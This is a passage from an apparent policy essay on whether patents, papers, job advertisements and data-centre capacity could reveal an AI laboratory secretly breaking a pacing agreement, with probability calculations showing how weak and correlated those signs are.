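The main drawback of relying on patents is delay. The US patent office (USPTO) publishes most applications soon after 18 months have passed since the earliest filing the applicant relies on. In the monthly example, certain detection had to come within 13 months. Parties could tolerate an 18-month delay only if they valued next month at about 96.2% of this month or more and every violator applied for a patent as soon as it broke the agreement.

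Applicants can also avoid publication. The USPTO does not publish applications that the applicant has already withdrawn, or provisional applications, which hold a filing date for a year. According to its *Requests for Nonpublication*, an applicant can also ask, on the day of filing, to keep an application unpublished. The applicant must certify that it has not filed, and will not file, for the same invention in a country that publishes after 18 months. The invention can stay secret if the office refuses the patent, but a granted patent is public. A laboratory that wants protection in Europe or Japan cannot use this option, but one that mainly wants secrecy gives up little by forgoing protection there.

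The US government can impose secrecy too. Under a 1951 law, defence agencies review sensitive patent applications. If an agency considers publication harmful to national security, the patent office must withhold the patent and order the inventor not to publish the invention. About 6,000 secrecy orders have been in force in recent years. In 1978 the NSA obtained one against a cipher device by George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and the government lifted it after protests. A laboratory under a secrecy order would look the same to its partners as one that had never filed an application, and it could not legally explain the difference.

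The most common way to avoid publication is not to apply for a patent. PatentVest, a patent research firm, describes trade secrecy as the opposite of patenting, because it protects an invention by never disclosing it. Secrecy suits AI training methods particularly well because a patent owner would have to notice when a rival uses the method, which happens inside the rival's own data centre. A party to a pacing agreement has much the same problem if it cannot see whether its partner has stopped.

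Grasso (2026) notes in *Valgono miliardi, ma non pubblicano ricerche* that Google patented parts of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, but the whole industry has in practice used it for free. Patents are more useful for product features, because competitors' versions are public. What AI companies patent is therefore a poor sample of what they know.

OpenAI applies for patents. The IPKat's *OpenAI's large language model (LLM) patents* (2024) counted eleven patents and applications made public that year, and argued that the company's reputation for relying on trade secrets was years out of date. OpenAI also asked for accelerated examination, and Sagacious Research's *OpenAI’s unconventional IP strategy for ChatGPT* (2024) puts the average time to grant at 11 months. The patent office publishes a patent on granting it, so these inventions became public within the 13-month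 limit. But a company decides which applications to accelerate, and it would not accelerate one that exposed a breach.

### One patent from start to finish

One of OpenAI's patents covers a way of using a language model to write docstrings, short plain-language descriptions of what a piece of code does. The work was part of Codex, the model behind the first version of the programming assistant GitHub Copilot.

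| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2021 | OpenAI publishes a paper on Codex, including a version that writes docstrings |
| August 2021 | OpenAI offers Codex to outside developers |
| July 2022 | OpenAI makes a provisional filing |
| May 2023 | OpenAI files the full application |
| January 2024 | The patent office publishes the application |
| June 2024 | The patent office grants the patent |

The application became public 18 months after the first filing, as the rule requires, but 29 months after the product came out. Anyone who had read the 2021 paper learned little about OpenAI's research from the application. Another OpenAI patent, on connecting a language model to outside services, became public faster. The patent office granted it on 5 March 2024, according to Patent Leaderboard's *Athyuttam Eleti*. That was almost a year after OpenAI announced plugins, which let ChatGPT use such services.

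In both cases, OpenAI described an invention in a patent after it had shown the public what the invention could do. A company has more reason to patent something it is about to sell than a method it intends to hide. Patents might still help an investigator years later, because they record inventors and dates that the company cannot easily revise.

### Why patent counts say little

GreyB, a company that sells patent research, lists 140 OpenAI patents worldwide in the 2026 edition of its page *OpenAI Patents*, 46 of them granted. The 2025 edition listed 37 in total. The count can rise this much without a matching rise in research, because many of the new entries may be older applications that have since become public, and OpenAI now also files in France and Japan, so one invention can count several times. The 2025 edition warned that OpenAI's filings appeared to have fallen in the latest two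 years only because the newest ones were not yet public.

Worldwide counts are even less informative. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the annual AI Index, found that patent offices granted 131,121 AI patents in 2024, up from 3,866 in 2010. China accounted for 74.2% of them, the United States for 12.1% and Europe for 3%. Patent data also arrive late, as these 2024 figures were the latest available in 2026.

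Patent counts seem to be a poor measure of frontier research. China has about six times as many AI patents as the United States, but the same chapter counts 50 notable AI models from the United States in 2025 and 30 from China. (Stanford HAI's web summary gives 59 and 35.) American patents also received 52% of the citations that later patents made to AI patents, compared with 30% for Chinese ones, though researchers dispute how well citations measure importance.

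Most AI patents have nothing to do with frontier models. The examples in the chapter include software that divides computing resources among services and a system that maps where natural hazards threaten infrastructure. OpenAI's 46 granted patents equal about 0.04% of the AI patents granted in 2024 alone. If OpenAI made a major discovery and did not patent it, the totals would look the same.

### Papers

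Papers can reveal as much detail as patents and usually come out sooner, sometimes within weeks of the work. But laboratories have no general duty to publish, and several have become more reluctant to do so.

In spring 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), seven current and former DeepMind scientists told the newspaper about a six-month embargo on generative AI papers that the company considered "strategic", and a requirement to get approval from several people. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds that the company reportedly held back work in which Google's models performed worse, and work that highlighted weaknesses in OpenAI's.

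Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* quotes one current researcher as saying, "I cannot imagine us putting out the Transformer paper for general use now." *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) reports that DeepMind defended the changes and said it remained committed to advancing research while balancing strategic and competitive interests. The scientists spoke anonymously and some had left the company, so they may not know how strictly it applied the rules.

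Such an embargo makes missing papers harder to interpret. If DeepMind were party to a pacing agreement, its partners could not treat six months without a paper as a warning, because a permitted strategic paper would also take at least that long. They would have seven months left before the 13-month limit, and ordinary writing and review would take up some of that time.

### How few papers AI companies publish

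In July 2026 the Stanford researcher John Ioannidis and two colleagues posted a study of 317 private AI companies valued at more than $1 billion on the preprint server bioRxiv. They searched for papers and preprints from 1998 to 2025 on which a company employee was the first or last author, usually a sign of a leading role. They found 2,077, Grasso reports. Herald Business' *Over half of AI unicorns have published zero research papers* gives the main results:

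- 166 of the companies, or 52.4%, had never led a paper.
- In 2025 the companies led 950 of the world's 919,486 AI papers, about 0.1%.
- Sixteen companies produced 59.9% of the group's papers and received 92% of its citations.
- The number of papers a company led had almost no correlation with its valuation (0.017).
- Only eight authors at OpenAI, which has about 4,500 employees, had five or more papers.

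These figures do not measure hidden research. Many of the 166 companies probably build products on other companies' models and have little to publish. The study leaves out publicly traded companies such as Google and Meta, and misses work that circulated only internally or that employees published without naming the company. Counting first and last authors also suits university papers better than reports with hundreds of contributors. Companies increasingly announce models in blog posts and technical reports, which a search of academic papers may miss. The study has not yet been peer reviewed.

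Even the total number of AI papers depends on the definition. The AI Index counted about 258,000 in 2024, less than a third of the figure that Ioannidis and his colleagues use for 2025, because it covers only English-language computer science. By its count, output has more than doubled since 2013 and rose 6.3% in 2024. The total can grow even while the laboratories that matter most publish less.

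Stanford HAI found signs of such a decline. Companies produced 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, but companies working alone accounted for 6 of the 100 most-cited AI publications of 2024, down from 19 in 2022. Part of the fall may come from joint papers with universities, which Stanford HAI counts separately. Google still contributed to 7 of the 100, as many as any other organisation. Developers did not release the training code for 80 of the 95 models, and they made it fully open for 4. In 2020, about as many models had fully open training code as had unreleased code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also stopped disclosing the size of some of their largest models and how long they trained them.

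In a separate Stanford project, researchers from four universities scored 13 companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about subjects such as training data, risks and the effects of their models on society. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports an average score of 40, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Meta fell from 60 to 31 and the French company Mistral from 55 to 18.

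The fall in the average overstates how much practices changed, because the researchers had changed the questions and added four companies, all of which finished in the bottom half. Training data and training compute were among the areas where the whole industry disclosed least, and a partner in a pacing agreement would especially want to know about both.

### Why one missing paper disappears in a general decline

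Flerov could infer hidden research from missing papers because physicists had published so many before the war. When laboratories publish little, a lack of papers is much weaker evidence of hidden research.

Suppose outsiders know that a laboratory has finished a project. They think there is a 10% chance that it led to a result the laboratory would always withhold, such as one that broke an agreement. Otherwise the result was ordinary, and the laboratory would publish it with probability r. No paper appears. The chance that the laboratory has the forbidden result is now

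0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × (1 − r)).

| Share of ordinary results the laboratory publishes (r) | Suspicion after no paper appears |
|---|---|
| 90% | 53% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 20% | 12% |
| 0% | 10% |

A missing paper is a serious warning when a laboratory publishes nearly everything, but it should hardly change outsiders' minds when the laboratory publishes only a fifth of its work. Such a laboratory needs no special effort to hide a forbidden result, because its ordinary commercial caution already keeps the result unpublished. According to Grasso, Chinese AI companies publish more consistently than American ones, so outsiders may learn more from an unexplained gap at a Chinese company.

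Outsiders can infer more from a missing document if the company has promised to publish it. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, a document that describes a model's abilities and safety tests. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) called this an apparent violation of promises Google had made to the US government and international bodies. A Google spokesperson told the magazine on 2 April that a report was "forthcoming", but a week later Google had still not published a card. In August, 60 British lawmakers accused the company of breaking its safety pledges (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*).

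If companies published 95% of promised reports on time, a missing one would raise suspicion from 10% to 69% by the same formula, but companies are less punctual than that. Fortune notes that OpenAI published its report on Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, weeks after releasing the tool. Meta published no technical report for its Llama 4 model. Promising reports by a set date would still take little effort and make a sharing agreement easier to monitor, provided that laboratories usually kept their promises. But these promises can cover only reports that the parties knew to ask for, and a company can publish a report on time and leave out the most important finding.

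### Safety research that stays inside

The forum post *On closed-door AI safety research* concludes with confidence that leading laboratories keep some safety research to themselves, though some people expect them to publish it even when they keep everything else secret. The post draws on public statements and on conversations with current and former employees. Its conclusions about why laboratories withhold this research are much less certain.

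Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work went unpublished and that OpenAI should do more to publish it. Steven Adler, another former employee, said he had met resistance on several projects when he wanted to publish research that drew attention to the risk of AI causing human extinction. A former policy researcher said it was much harder to publish research that described a problem without offering a solution.

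Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, said most of OpenAI's research relevant to that risk comes out. He added that he might be unusually good at ignoring pressure. One Anthropic staff member said the company's policy was to publish safety research even when doing so hurt it commercially, though it did not publish everything. Another said researchers were very free to publish but had to weigh the value of a paper against the work of writing it.

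Both accounts can be true, because two researchers at one company can have different experiences and "safety" covers many kinds of work. French-Owen was mostly describing practical risks such as abuse and manipulation, while Gao meant research on extinction. But the post relies on a small number of people, some of them unnamed, and gives no estimate of how much work stays inside the company.

According to the post, most unpublished safety work probably stays unpublished for ordinary reasons. Writing a good paper takes time, and many safety improvements are too small to justify one. Researchers may also fear that attackers will use a finding, or that future models will learn bad behaviour from papers that describe it. The post also suggests possible commercial motives. A company might want to be known as the only safe one, or might hide a safety method that it finds too expensive to use. In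 a 2025 study by Sandhaus and colleagues that the post cites, employees of self-driving car companies described safety knowledge as a competitive advantage they would rather not share.

In March 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft agreed, through an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying advances in capability. From what is public, the agreement does not seem to include methods for making models safer, and it is unclear how binding it is. If one of the four withheld a vulnerability, a shortage of published safety papers would not reveal it, because such papers were already scarce, mostly for innocent reasons.

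### Hiring

A laboratory usually has to recruit specialists before it can start work in a new field, so its job advertisements can reveal its plans early. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* describes a daily archive of Anthropic's and OpenAI's postings. Outsiders can use it to see which teams are growing, what skills they need and when a kind of job first appeared, even if the company later removes the advertisement.

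A run of job advertisements for lattice cryptographers would show that a company was interested in the field, but not whether the new staff were meant to attack encryption or protect the company's own systems, or whether they had succeeded. Rapid growth also produces many such advertisements, as does staff turnover, because a company replacing a departing specialist posts the same job as one starting a programme.

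Job advertisements also miss people who move within a company. In July 2026 the Financial Times analysed recent job moves at Google DeepMind and found that most of the AlphaFold papers' original authors had new assignments. AlphaFold is DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team* says the newspaper interpreted the moves as part of an overhaul of Google's research strategy. Outsiders learned about the change of direction because known researchers had moved, but the newspaper also had inside sources to help interpret the moves.

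Tracking individual researchers can also produce false alarms. A university scientist who stops publishing may have joined a secret project, but may also have taken a job in industry. Schneier on Security's *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* cites a model, built from data on nearly seven million papers, in which highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times as likely to move to industry the following year as ten-year veterans with average citations. The researchers a monitor would watch most closely are therefore also the most likely to stop publishing for ordinary reasons.

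A company can easily keep job advertisements from revealing secret research by wording them vaguely, recruiting through personal contacts or reassigning its own staff. A secret project of ten people would occupy about 0.2% of the staff at a company of 4,500. AI is also likely to weaken the connection between hiring and research, because a laboratory that can expand a project by running more agents has less need to advertise. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling roughly every month.

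### Computing capacity

Large data centres are the hardest of these signs to hide. They need land, building permits, power lines and cooling equipment, and construction takes long enough for outsiders to notice them before they are finished. Epoch estimates the capacity of large sites from satellite photographs, permits and company announcements. Cooling equipment is often visible from above, and its size roughly indicates how much power the chips inside can use.

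Suppliers also report their sales, whether or not a laboratory wants them to. Epoch estimates that the total computing power of the TPUs shipped by Broadcom, the chipmaker that makes these AI chips with Google, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. According to the AI Index, the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025 was equivalent to 17.1 million H100 chips, and AI data centres had a power capacity of 29.6 gigawatts, comparable to New York state's peak demand.

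These figures show a laboratory's computing capacity but not how the laboratory uses it, because the same chips train models, run experiments and answer customers' questions. Amodei said that Anthropic had postponed training a model by at least six weeks. Satellite photographs could not have confirmed this, because the company could have used the chips to serve customers in the meantime. Telling these uses apart requires inspecting the workloads.

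Ordinary growth in computing also makes secret research hard to detect. Epoch estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, and that its spending is growing about fourfold a year. That is roughly 12% a month, so less than four weeks of normal growth would add as much computing as a secret project that used a tenth of the company's total. Epoch's estimates of how many chips each laboratory uses would have to be unusually precise to reveal such a project.

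Tracking computing capacity cannot reveal small experiments. Eight H100s, the amount Scher called effectively undetectable, draw about 10 kilowatts with their supporting equipment, while a one-gigawatt data centre draws 100,000 times as much.

Computing estimates can also mislead outsiders who use them to test for a capability jump. According to the AI Index, when Epoch lacks better information about how much computing went into a model, it sometimes infers the amount from the model's test scores. Using that estimate to predict the model's scores would be circular. If a secret method doubled efficiency, the scores would rise and so would the estimate of computing, leaving no unexplained improvement to reveal the method.

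Capacity estimates are most useful for a pacing agreement that limits very large training runs. A laboratory without access to enough chips cannot carry out a forbidden run, and its partners can estimate how many chips it has. It can make that estimate harder by renting capacity from several cloud companies or spreading work over many sites, but it would struggle to hide a new gigawatt-scale site for long.

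### Combining the indicators

None of these indicators proves much alone, so outsiders may look for several at once. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance that a laboratory is secretly working on a forbidden subject. They notice that it is advertising for more specialists in that field, has leased much more computing capacity and has published fewer papers. Each sign is three times as likely if the secret project exists as if it does not.

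A probability of 10% equals odds of 1 to 9. Each sign multiplies the odds by 3, so if the three signs are independent, together they multiply the odds by 27. The odds become 27 to 9, or a probability of 75%.

But all three signs could come from ordinary growth. A laboratory that has just raised money hires more people, leases more chips and keeps its researchers too busy with products to write papers. If the signs always occur together for this reason, the second and third add no evidence beyond the first. Outsiders should then multiply the odds by 3 only once, which gives 3 to 9, or 25%. If they can also establish that the growth has an innocent cause and would have happened with or without hidden research, they should return to about 10%.

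Real cases probably lie in between. Suppose each of three signs appears at 90% of laboratories with a secret project and 30% of those without one. Among the laboratories without one, a fifth are growing fast and show each sign 90% of the time, and the rest show each sign 15% of the time. All three signs then appear together at 14.9% of laboratories without a secret project, compared with 2.7% if the signs were independent.

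| How the signs are related | Combined effect on the odds | Chance of a secret project |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 27 times | 75% |
| Partly due to growth | 4.9 times | 35% |
| Always occur together | 3 times | 25% |

In the middle case, outsiders who ignored growth would be 75% sure when the evidence justified 35%. Comparing several laboratories would help, because a boom in the whole industry affects them all. Evidence such as an employee's report or a leaked document would help more than this comparison or another count of advertisements or chips, because growth does not produce it.

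The calculation also assumes that the laboratory does not hide the signs. If it is growing no faster than usual and the signs are independent, each missing sign divides the odds of a secret project by 7, because a laboratory with such a project lacks a given sign 10% of the time and one without lacks it 70% of the time. A laboratory that recruits its specialists privately but shows the other two signs would reduce the probability outsiders assign to a secret project from 75% to 12.5%.

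Outsiders who expect some laboratories with secret projects to recruit privately will give job advertisements less weight. If they think half of the laboratories with secret projects do this, they should put the chance of a secret project at 60% when all three signs appear and at 44% when only the advertisements are missing.
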